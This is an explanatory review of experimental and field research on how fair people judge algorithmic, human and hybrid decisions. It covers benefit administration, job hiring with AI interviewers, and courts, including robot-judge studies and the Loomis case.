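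People rated police officers no higher than the machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses by American police, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers. In the school setting, the human decision-maker was an admissions board, and people may trust a group more than a single official.

Participants also rated how accurately they thought each procedure would estimate the risk or chance of success. High involvement again scored highest (5.20), followed by low involvement (5.01), human alone (4.90) and machine alone (4.83). The last two were statistically indistinguishable. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that statistical models usually predict better than people, so participants probably underrated the machine.

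The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. A considerable part of the advantage of high involvement over a human alone seemed to come from people expecting the combination to make fewer mistakes. But perceived accuracy did not explain the low fairness ratings for the machine. The control account of procedural justice fits the first finding, and the relational account could explain the second.

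Low involvement seems to combine these two effects. On average, participants rated it slightly more accurate than a human alone, but not fairer. At any given accuracy rating, they tended to consider it less fair than a human alone, though this result was only marginally significant. An agency that uses software this way may gain some perceived fairness from better predictions and lose about as much because its officials rarely look at the case.

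These explanations are tentative because the researchers did not vary accuracy themselves. They also asked about fairness before accuracy, so a participant who liked a procedure might have called it accurate for that reason alone.

The sample was not typical of the American public either. All participants worked on Mechanical Turk, 63% were men, and most had a degree. Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than other participants did, and rated even the machine as more accurate (5.34 against 4.68), although much of the public argument about algorithms concerns bias against Black people. Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, apparently in part because they expected less accuracy.

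### Studies that disagree

If these results held generally, an organisation could make an automated decision feel fairer by having a human examine every case. Other experiments support this to very different degrees, and one suggests the opposite.

The largest gain was in the second study by Yurrita and colleagues, an experiment with 223 people from an online panel. They read about a municipality that wanted to find homes illegally let to tourists. In the automated version, an AI assessed properties that someone had reported and determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the hybrid version, the AI screened the properties, and a civil servant evaluated its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the warning. Participants saw a diagram of the process and an example case.

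They then rated the decision-maker, from −3 to +3, on three qualities psychologists use to measure trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (sticking to acceptable principles). The hybrid scored higher on all three. Whether a human was involved accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence, which are large effects given that only a few sentences were changed. People also rated the process 1.25 points fairer when a human was involved, more than double the largest gap that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found.

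Adding a civil servant made the municipality seem less uncaring, but people still didn't think it meant well. The average benevolence rating was −0.49 for the hybrid, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Yurrita and colleagues suspect the ratings were low partly because citizens cannot choose to deal with a different municipality, and partly because a warning seemed harsh.

Their interviews with landlords suggest why people might want the civil servant. Thirteen of the 21 praised the AI's ability to process data, and eight thought civil servants could correct its errors. One concluded that "there has to be someone checking" because licence databases can be out of date.

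In the experiment, perceived ability could statistically account for the whole effect of the human on perceived fairness. This can be compatible with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that doubts about accuracy did not explain the dislike of machines, because the ability questions also covered how well the decision-maker could adapt to changing conditions, and people can think a program accurate but inflexible. Perceived integrity could also account for the whole effect when the researchers analysed it separately. Both results can hold only if the ability and integrity ratings overlap heavily, so participants may have formed one general impression of the decision-maker and expressed it in every answer.

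Wang, Harper and Zhu found almost nothing. Half of their workers read that the algorithm made the final decision, and the other half that staff then considered the algorithm's decision case by case. The workers who read about staff rated the process only 0.09 points fairer, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such an estimate) of 0.113. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, is therefore

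0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.113 = −0.13 to 0.31

This is consistent with a small gain, such as the 0.20-point difference between low human involvement and the machine alone in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, but not with a gain of 0.56 or 1.25 points.

Later publications summarise Nagtegaal's hybrid results differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that the hybrid fell between the human and the algorithm and was not statistically different from the human. Chaire administration numérique reports that a hybrid raised perceived justice for simple decisions and did not lower it for complex ones. Nagtegaal concludes that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision can increase perceived justice for complex decisions.

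The two experiments' different designs resolve most of the confusion. Each Dutch employee read about only one arrangement, while the British employees compared them all. Employees preferred a hybrid for complex decisions only when they compared the arrangements side by side, so the increase in Nagtegaal's conclusion must come from the British experiment. For simple decisions, the starting point was lower because employees preferred the algorithm to the manager.

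Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026), in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, report an online experiment with 224 people on ethically sensitive decisions. The hybrid scored lower on procedural justice than a human alone or an AI alone. Explanations improved the ratings of all three somewhat but did not close the gap, which was largely explained by differences in perceived benevolence. Merz and colleagues call the reaction "hybrid dysphoria", a discomfort they attribute to the ambiguity of humans and AI working together.

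| Study | What the human does | Comparison | Result for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Always analyses the case before deciding | Human alone and AI alone | Fairer than both, by 0.31 and 0.56 points |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Has the final say but analyses only some cases | Human alone and AI alone | About as fair as a human, 0.20 points fairer than AI |
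| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Considers each of the algorithm's decisions | AI alone | No clear difference (0.09 points) |
| Nagtegaal, Dutch employees | Decides with the help of an algorithm | Human alone, complex decisions | No clear difference |
| Nagtegaal, British employees | Decides with the help of an algorithm | Human alone, complex decisions, side by side | Fairer |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Evaluates each AI result and decides | AI alone | 1.25 points fairer |
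| Merz and colleagues | Decides together with an AI | Human alone and AI alone | Less fair than both |

### Does advisory control explain the disagreement?

Yurrita and colleagues propose that the human's role made the difference. They gave their civil servant advisory control, whereas they say earlier studies mainly used supervisory control, which people may see as less effective human involvement.

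The idea is plausible, because an official who must decide each case has to act before the tenant's benefit stops, whereas one who monitors can let it stop by doing nothing. But the earlier studies don't fit this explanation well. Yurrita and colleagues count the experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu as supervisory, but its participants read that staff considered the algorithm's decisions case by case. Most readers would probably see that as closer to advisory control than to monitoring. If so, one advisory arrangement produced a large gain and another produced none.

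Nagtegaal's study is also hard to classify. Yurrita and colleagues describe its hybrid as advisory in their review of earlier work, but later group it with studies they call mainly supervisory. Chaire administration numérique describes a manager who confirms the algorithm's decision, which could fit either label. This leaves only one clear case where supervisory control failed to help, which is weak support for a general rule. In that case, an earlier study by Yurrita's own group, a human checked only the loan decisions in which the AI had low confidence.

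Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide a better test because they randomly varied the human's role within one experiment. High human involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement, so the human's role mattered. But the human had the final say in both arrangements, and only the amount of human analysis changed.

Their result is therefore better evidence about the effect of attention than about the effect of decision authority. People gave a higher rating when someone was sure to study each case than when the same person, with the same power, usually relied on the algorithm. The lower rating was still slightly above the one for the machine alone, so people may value occasional human attention a little. Few real notices are explicit enough for people to tell which of these roles the human has.

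A proper test of Yurrita and colleagues' explanation would keep the amount of human work the same and change only who decides. In one version, an official might read every file and then approve or reject the AI's recommendation. In the other, the official would read the same files, but the AI's decision would take effect unless the official overrode it. None of these experiments made that comparison. Until one does, the fairest reading is that people want someone to examine their case, and that advisory control helps when it makes clear that someone has.

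### Sample size and side-by-side comparisons

Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. A rough formula gives the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, where *n* is the number of people in each group:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/*n*)

With the standard deviation of 1.55 from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the smallest detectable difference is 0.31 points for their groups of about 400. It is 0.36 points for two groups of 290, roughly as in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, and 0.58 points for Yurrita and colleagues' groups of about 112. If Nagtegaal's 109 Dutch employees were evenly split between a manager, an algorithm and a hybrid, each group had about 36 people, and the smallest detectable difference would be about one point.

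Nagtegaal's Dutch experiment was too small to detect whether people rate a hybrid decision a few tenths of a point fairer than a human one, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found, so its result is compatible with theirs. The study of British employees was more sensitive because each employee rated every arrangement, which cancelled out differences between generous and harsh raters.

Sample size doesn't resolve the biggest conflict. Wang, Harper and Zhu had more than twice as many participants as Yurrita and colleagues and should easily have detected a gain of 1.25 points. The gain that Yurrita and colleagues found is also unlikely to be pure luck, since it is about twice the size their sample needed to detect an effect. The penalty for hybrids that Merz and colleagues found is less certain. If each of their 224 participants judged one arrangement, there were about 75 people per arrangement,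 enough to detect differences of about 0.7 points on a similar scale. Small experiments tend to reach statistical significance when chance exaggerates an effect, so a larger repetition might find a smaller penalty.

Seeing arrangements side by side can also change how fair people think they are. Someone who sees a manager deciding alone next to a manager using an algorithm can easily notice that the second arrangement keeps the manager and adds a check. Someone who sees only the second may wonder why the manager needs an algorithm. This could explain the difference between Nagtegaal's two experiments. But it can't explain why Wang, Harper and Zhu disagree with Yurrita and colleagues, because in both studies each participant saw only one arrangement.

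### Wording and unclear responsibility

The descriptions of the human differed in more than formal role. Participants in the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues saw a whole process built around either an AI alone or an AI and a civil servant, with a diagram and an example. They then answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity. By the time they rated the fairness of the process, they had thought about the civil servant, or the absence of one, for several minutes.

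The workers studied by Wang, Harper and Zhu were given a single sentence about the staff, alongside information on who had built the algorithm, what kind of model it was, how much the organisation published about it and how often it made mistakes for different groups. They then learned whether they had passed. They probably did not miss the sentence about the staff, because quiz questions checked that they had understood the description, but it may have seemed unimportant next to their own result. Real decision letters are similar, because a tenant who opens one will look for the amount of money before reading how the council uses software.

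This could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Yurrita and colleagues measured how people judge a human reviewer when they concentrate on the decision-maker, while Wang, Harper and Zhu measured how much the reviewer matters among everything else. The smaller number is probably the better guide to what a line about human review would achieve in a letter, though neither is simply wrong.

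Unclear responsibility might explain why the hybrid scored below both the human and the software in the study by Merz and colleagues. If people only added up the good and bad points of each, a hybrid should usually score somewhere between the two, or above both if each corrects the other's mistakes. Either something about the combination itself bothered people, or the result was chance.

The low rating may arise because a human who shares a decision with an AI seems to be avoiding the work or the blame. People don't expect kindness from a program, but a manager who could have considered an employee's circumstances and let software do part of it may appear not to care. This would fit the finding that perceived benevolence largely explained the low rating. By contrast, in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's description of high involvement, the human would always do their own analysis before deciding,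 which left little room for this suspicion.

If that explanation is right, hybrids should do better when the description names one person who answers for the decision and states what that person checked, even if the software does the same work. Researchers could test this, and a finding that these details made no difference would count against the explanation. The explanation must also account for Yurrita and colleagues' finding of higher benevolence for a hybrid than for an AI alone, although their description made the civil servant clearly responsible for sending the warning.

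People who lose may also react differently to a human's involvement than people who win. Among workers in the study by Wang, Harper and Zhu who saw similar error rates for every group, those who passed rated the process about 0.22 points fairer if staff had considered the decision, while those who failed rated it about 0.20 points less fair. The difference between the two reactions fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be chance. But it fits the relational account, because a rejection may feel more like a personal judgement if staff have considered it than if it comes from a program alone.

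## What do job applicants accept?

Hiring is the most common use of AI in personnel departments. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Unlike someone claiming housing benefit, a job applicant can often withdraw and apply elsewhere, so researchers can observe what applicants do as well as ask what they think. When surveyed, applicants sometimes object to AI that they then accept in practice, but this depends heavily on what the AI does.

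### What the algorithm leaves out

An applicant for a call-centre job might have a two-year gap in her work history because she was looking after her father. A recruiter who notices the gap can ask her about it, while software that scores CVs may just count two missing years.

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) use the term algorithmic reductionism for the belief that algorithms ignore qualities that are hard to quantify and take the remaining facts out of context. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people, and a randomised experiment with 1,654 more in an organisation, people considered personnel decisions by algorithms less fair than identical decisions by humans. This belief helped to explain the difference. The objection has little to do with prejudice, because software could treat men and women exactly alike and still take no account of an applicant's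 family circumstances.

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee found that such objections depend on the task. People thought algorithms were about as fair as human managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, which they thought required human judgement. Nagtegaal later found a similar difference between simple and complex decisions among public employees.

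*Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four online studies in which people took the role of job applicants. Participants rated hiring driven by an algorithm as less fair than hiring by humans alone or by humans with an algorithm's help, whether or not the outcome was favourable. They seem to have objected more to leaving the decision to an algorithm than to using one at all.

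Lee's experiment and the one by Newman and colleagues predate AI that can discuss a gap in a CV with an applicant. Later work mostly agrees with them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chun and colleagues on the concern that automated evaluation cannot weigh individual circumstances. The 2026 meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues found lower average ratings for algorithmic personnel decisions.

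Either account of procedural justice could explain the objection. The applicant may fear that software will wrongly reject her because it lacks a relevant fact, or she may feel insulted that nobody cared to ask. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary how often the system is wrong.

### What job seekers would trade for a human

Wang and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with American job seekers. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the chance that people would choose it.

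| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, instead of 30% | 0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal (a human re-reviews a rejection on request) | 0.156 |
| Opt-out (applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start) | 0.129 |
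| Meaningful explanation of the decision | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Having a human in charge therefore mattered about as much as preventing 200 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants. The least valued feature was the bias audit, which New York City's hiring law requires.

To compare two complete systems, one can add up their features. Suppose that Employer A lets an accurate AI decide alone. It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and an independent auditor checks it for bias. Employer B has a recruiter who decides with AI advice and allows appeals, but wrongly rejects 30%. Measured against an AI that decides alone, wrongly rejects 30% and offers nothing else, the two systems score:

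A: 0.285 + 0.068 = 0.353

B: 0.287 + 0.156 = 0.443

B leads by 0.090, so if people choose at random between equally attractive systems, they should choose B over A about 59% of the time (0.50 + 0.09), even though B wrongly rejects three times as many qualified people.

These sums are only approximate, because each effect is an average over all the other features, and features can interact. Adding the effects of all the best features gives a rise of 1.05, but a probability cannot rise by more than 1. The sums are most reliable for systems that are fairly evenly matched, like these two.

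The preference for a human seems to have been widespread, with about 77% of respondents choosing systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one. That figure is imprecise because each person made only eight choices. Having been evaluated by an AI before didn't seem to weaken the preference. The effect of including a human was 0.269 among those with that experience and 0.282 among everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

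### Do applicants want an appeal because the AI makes mistakes?

Offering an appeal raised the chance that applicants would choose a system by 0.150 when its error rate was 10% and by 0.151 when it was 30%. If an appeal were valuable only because it corrects mistakes, the increase should have been about three times as large at the higher error rate, or about 0.450.

Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether each feature's value had stayed the same. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because a small or noisy study can miss a real change. Before examining the data, they set 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would consider negligible. They would conclude that a value had stayed the same only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change fell within that range.

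| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

Appeal is the best test of the two accounts because it is the most direct way to reverse a wrongful rejection. When the error rate rose by 20 percentage points, the value of appeal rose by only 0.022, even at the top of the confidence interval. If the value that comes from correcting errors is proportional to the error rate, it made up at most 0.011 of the 0.150 total at a 10% error rate, or about 7%.

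The respondents did consider error rates, choosing systems with a 10% error rate 64% of the time and those with a 30% rate 36% of the time. They also preferred systems that allowed an appeal, but this preference was no stronger when the error rate was higher.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the control account, but weaker evidence for the relational account, because Wang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. Applicants might think that an employer with so many wrongful rejections would also handle appeals badly, which could offset the greater need for appeals. Or they might take the existence of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. A general distrust of unaccountable systems would also produce the same pattern.

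Human involvement is the exception in the table, but its effect changed in the opposite direction from what the control account predicts. With error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the effect was 0.285, 0.289 and 0.239. The confidence interval for the change extends beyond −0.05, so Wang and colleagues could not conclude that the effect had stayed the same. They also don't conclude that people value a human less when the system is worse. The drop appears only at the highest error rate and is not statistically significant in a logit model, which measures changes in odds rather than in percentage points. The results may differ partly because people rarely chose an AI acting alone with a 30% error rate (about one time in five, by a rough calculation from the published averages), so removing the human could not lower the chance of choice much further.

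The wording may also have made human involvement a poor test of error correction. The stated error rate could describe the whole system, including the human. An applicant who reads that a human decides and that the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people could reasonably conclude that the human doesn't catch many mistakes. This is less of a problem for appeals, which come after the rejection.

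The choices were hypothetical and the safeguards had no downside, but the experiment also has other limits. The respondents came from an online panel and do not represent all American job seekers. They learned whether a system offered an appeal or an explanation, but not how good it was. An appeal would count as "available" even if the recruiter approved the rejection without rereading the application.

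### Does it matter who has the last word?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people preferred AI advice to AI screening by only 0.030. This is surprising if they want a human to consider their circumstances. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the AI passes 100 of them to a manager, and the manager hires ten. The AI makes 900 of the 990 rejections, and no human reads those applications. If the AI only gave advice, the manager could read all 1,000.

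The preference for advice also did not grow noticeably as errors became more common, even though only a human who sees the rejected applications can reverse the decision for people the AI wrongly turned down.

In *Who should be first?*, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) asked 134 American employees to read about a company with two rounds of interviews. In one version, AI interviewers decided who passed the first round and managers decided who got an offer. In the other, managers went first and the AI made the final choice. On a five-point scale, people rated the fairness of the process at 3.28 when managers went last and 2.80 when the AI did. A second experiment, on a promotion decision with 183 employees in China, found almost the same gap (3.55 against 3.06).

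Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fit between the AI's ability and its power. People assume that whoever makes the final choice has more power and therefore needs more ability, and they doubt that AI has enough. The Chinese experiment tested this by describing the AI as either good or poor at recognising candidates' qualities. Giving the AI the final choice reduced perceived fairness through poorer fit by an estimated 0.64 points when the AI was described as poor, and by 0.13 points when it was described as good, though the confidence interval for the smaller estimate included zero.

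The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. In the American experiment, ratings of fit and fairness had a correlation of 0.85, so people may have expressed one general opinion twice. The descriptions of the AI's ability changed people's opinion of it only slightly, from 2.99 to 3.33. If applicants now think more highly of AI than they did in 2023, the order may matter less to them. Neither experiment included an all-human process, so Jiang and colleagues can't say whether people find AI screening as fair as that.

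Gescher (2023), in *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, also found that it matters how the work is divided between the human and the AI. In this master's thesis, 797 employees rated ways of deciding on promotions, bonuses and training. They rated some hybrids no fairer than full automation, and gave the highest ratings to one in which the AI and the human each evaluated what they were better at judging.

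The results on order fit poorly with the idea that people mainly want a human to examine their case. When managers go first, every applicant meets a human, yet people considered this less fair than having AI go first and turn many applicants away. Perhaps they imagined themselves getting through the first round, or paid attention only to who made the offer. Either way, employers that screen with AI can say that "a human decides" and get most of the approval that a human decision receives, while giving most rejected applicants no human attention.

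### Applicants who spoke to an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied real job applicants in partnership with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, 67,056 applications qualified for an interview. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants to a human recruiter and others to an AI voice agent, and let the rest choose. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. The recruiter then decided using the recording, the transcript and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test.

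| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Applicants still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Acceptance rate among those with an offer | 93.64% | 92.14% |
| Willingness to recommend the firm (1 to 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

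The differences in acceptance and willingness to recommend could be due to chance. Applicants also rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer of those it interviewed felt discriminated against because of their gender.

About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%. The first three rows of the table include everyone assigned to each interviewer, so offers rose despite these losses. In a 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

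These interviews may have avoided much of the problem that Newman and colleagues describe. The AI used the same guide as the recruiters, who tailor their follow-up questions to details such as gaps in employment. It covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. An applicant who had cared for her father could tell the AI about it, and the recruiter who later judged her interview could hear her explanation.

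The fairness ratings call for some caution. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been less likely to do so. Jabarian also became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cautions that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. More importantly for the question of control, the AI never made the hiring decisions. The experiment is evidence that applicants accept an AI interviewer when they know that a human will judge them, but it can't show what they would think of an AI that also chose whom to hire.

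### Why most applicants chose the AI

Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, suggests they may have considered the AI more objective, preferred a standardised interview or found it convenient.

Convenience was probably a large part of why applicants chose the AI, because it could interview them at any time, including immediately after the invitation. The way the firm asked may have helped too. If applicants who had applied online didn't choose in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. A human recruiter asked those who came to a recruitment office. Among online applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% in the offices. These groups differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of who asked, but a clear majority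 chose the AI even when a recruiter asked them in person.

The choice can also affect how employers see an applicant. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data. In the model, an employer that treats the choice as information about ability hires more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even when applicants know the employer is drawing conclusions from their choice.

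Opting out may therefore put applicants at a disadvantage that didn't arise in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where people could have a human from the start without anyone holding it for or against them. An employer could avoid this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

### Applicants who spoke to nobody

A field experiment in the United States produced a much worse reaction. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators and got 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants, chosen at random, to record answers to set questions online, with no interviewer present. Half of these invitations said an AI would evaluate the recording, and half said the hiring team would. Other applicants were invited to a live video interview, and a control group only had to click a link to confirm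 they were still interested.

| What the applicant had to do | Who would evaluate it | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm interest | No evaluation | 85% |
| Attend a live video interview | Human | 68% |
| Record audio answers | Human | 44% |
| Record audio answers | AI | about 42% |
| Record video answers | Human | about 39% |
| Record video answers | AI | about 36% |

Evaluation by AI made little difference, reducing completion by about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −7 to +1). Having to record an interview made a far bigger difference. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 68% attended a live one. The live group had just 94 people, but its true rate was probably at least 59%.

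This is in tension with the large preference for human decisions that Wang and colleagues found. Their respondents saw "AI decides alone" beside other arrangements and had to choose, whereas these applicants got one invitation and had to decide whether to spend time on it. At that point, applicants may see who evaluates the recording as a minor detail. On these figures, an employer that replaced its AI evaluator with a human but kept the recordings would win back very few applicants.

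People who avoided the recordings may have been put off by their chances of getting the job rather than objecting to the process on principle. Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine getting one of the invitations. Those who read about a recorded interview gave it a lower fairness rating than the others gave a live one (6.64 against 7.84 out of 10). But they also thought the employer had invited a larger share of the applicants (35% against 21%), which would mean a smaller chance of getting the job.

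The evidence that competition puts people off is stronger. Avery and colleagues told some participants that the employer had invited 75% of applicants and others that it had invited 3%. The average likelihood of doing the interview was 6.49 out of 10 in one group and 8.48 in the other. They did not vary fairness in this way, and found only that people who considered the interview fairer were also more willing to do it.

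Recorded interviews deterred strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among people with a college degree, 41% completed a recorded interview, while 67% attended a live one. Women's completion rate for recordings was 5.1 points lower than men's, even though the AI gave the women who completed them higher scores than human evaluators did. The AI's scores also predicted who would be in a new or more senior job a year later at least twice as well as the human scores. As in Employer A's case, applicants can prefer to avoid a process that is better at judging them.

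The results of the two field experiments might be consistent if applicants mainly want an interviewer who responds to them. The voice agent in the Philippines asked follow-up questions and answered applicants' questions, while the American platform only recorded their responses. A responsive AI may give applicants enough of a voice, particularly if a human listens to the interview afterwards. But the experiments also differed in country, type of job and how much applicants needed the work. An employer could test the explanation by randomly assigning applicants for the same job to a human interviewer, a conversational AI or a platform that only records them.

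### Applying without approving

None of this behaviour directly shows whether applicants think an employer is entitled to use AI. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet about 150 of the 1,919 respondents in Wang and colleagues' study doubted that employers had the right to use AI this way but still intended to apply.

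In the Philippines, 65% of survey respondents who had a choice of interviewer and expected AI to affect them badly at work still chose the AI. They may have thought the AI was a fair interviewer but worried about their future jobs, or they may have disliked it but wanted an interview that same day.

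## What do people accept from courts?

Courts follow stricter procedures than employers do because a criminal defendant may be sent to prison and can't choose another court, the way a job applicant who dislikes an employer's software can apply elsewhere. Courts normally hear both sides, usually in public. The judge gives reasons for the decision and answers for it by name, and a higher court can overturn it.

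Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite two legal philosophers who consider the hearing essential. Lon Fuller argues that a court differs from other authorities because the person affected can present proofs and arguments for a decision in their favour, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the court's integrity. On that view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot judge, however accurate it is. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Both are claims about what a court should be, and the public may not share them.

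### Where AI enters a court's work

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to prison had seen a risk score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge how it had calculated his score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using the score did not violate his right to due process. The court also required that the score not be the deciding factor, and that the judge give independent reasons for the sentence and remain free to disagree with the software.

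This is the strictest legal form of advisory control, though it doesn't show how often judges depart from such scores. Loomis had a hearing, a human judge and reasons, but he still couldn't challenge the calculation.

AI now also helps to write judgments. Chinese courts use software to find similar cases and draft judgments, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), while American courts have been more cautious, partly because of their early experience with risk scores. Glavina points out in *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* that European judges and clerks also use AI informally, without clear guidelines. In *Judges On AI*, Albright, a federal judge in Texas, suggests that software could organise the material for hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for the contested issues.

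Some judges have trusted AI too much. In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that AI had invented. Quebec's courts responded with joint guidelines. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises them. Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons.

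Elsewhere the rules are less settled. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that one South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments, and that the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft in October 2026. A bill introduced in New York would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their decisions, according to *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (Observer Today, 2026).

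Arbitration has gone further. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* describes a system, promoted by the former judge Bridget McCormack, that handles only disputes the parties argue entirely in documents, so they have no chance to speak to anybody. A human takes part at every stage and issues the final award.

In a 2025 National Center for State Courts survey of 1,000 registered American voters, cited in Law360's *Judges On AI*, 51% agreed more with a statement that AI will hurt state courts, partly by causing mistakes that judges and staff can't always catch.

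### Human judges and robot judges

Chen and colleagues tested how fair people would find an AI that replaced the judge. In September 2020, they had 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case. In one version, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In another, he is denied bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, a teller has a fatal heart attack, and Smith gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

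Each participant read one version, in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision. Both versions described the decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. The averages below are derived from the published regression.

| Case | What John could lose | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | $2,500 | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
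| Bail | His freedom until the trial | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | Up to ten extra years in prison | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all three cases, the AI scored 0.47 points lower. The gap looks larger when more is at stake, but the differences between the cases could easily be due to chance.

The type of case made more difference than the type of judge. Participants rated even the human arbitrator's procedure as less fair than sentencing by an algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration, though the study wasn't designed to test this. Participants may also have thought the shop owed John his money. If people do distrust arbitration, having a human sign an AI's award may not help much.

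### How much a hearing helps

The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing. In the AI version, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Finally, they varied whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. An uninterpretable decision came from a process too complex to describe in simple terms.

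A second study in March 2021 repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. The AI scored 0.58 points lower overall. A hearing added an average of 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30, almost the same as in the first study. The table, again calculated from the published regressions, shows the results for each kind of judge separately.

| Procedure in the bail case | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
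| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing made the AI seem fairer, but it did at least as much for the human. The gap therefore narrows only if the AI offers something that the human doesn't. An AI that holds a hearing trails a human who does not by 0.29 points, instead of 0.52. If the AI also gives an interpretable decision and the human gives neither, the two improvements together should add about

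0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582

which matches the overall gap of 0.578. Chen and colleagues indeed found no significant difference between those two procedures. They call this approach algorithmic offsetting.

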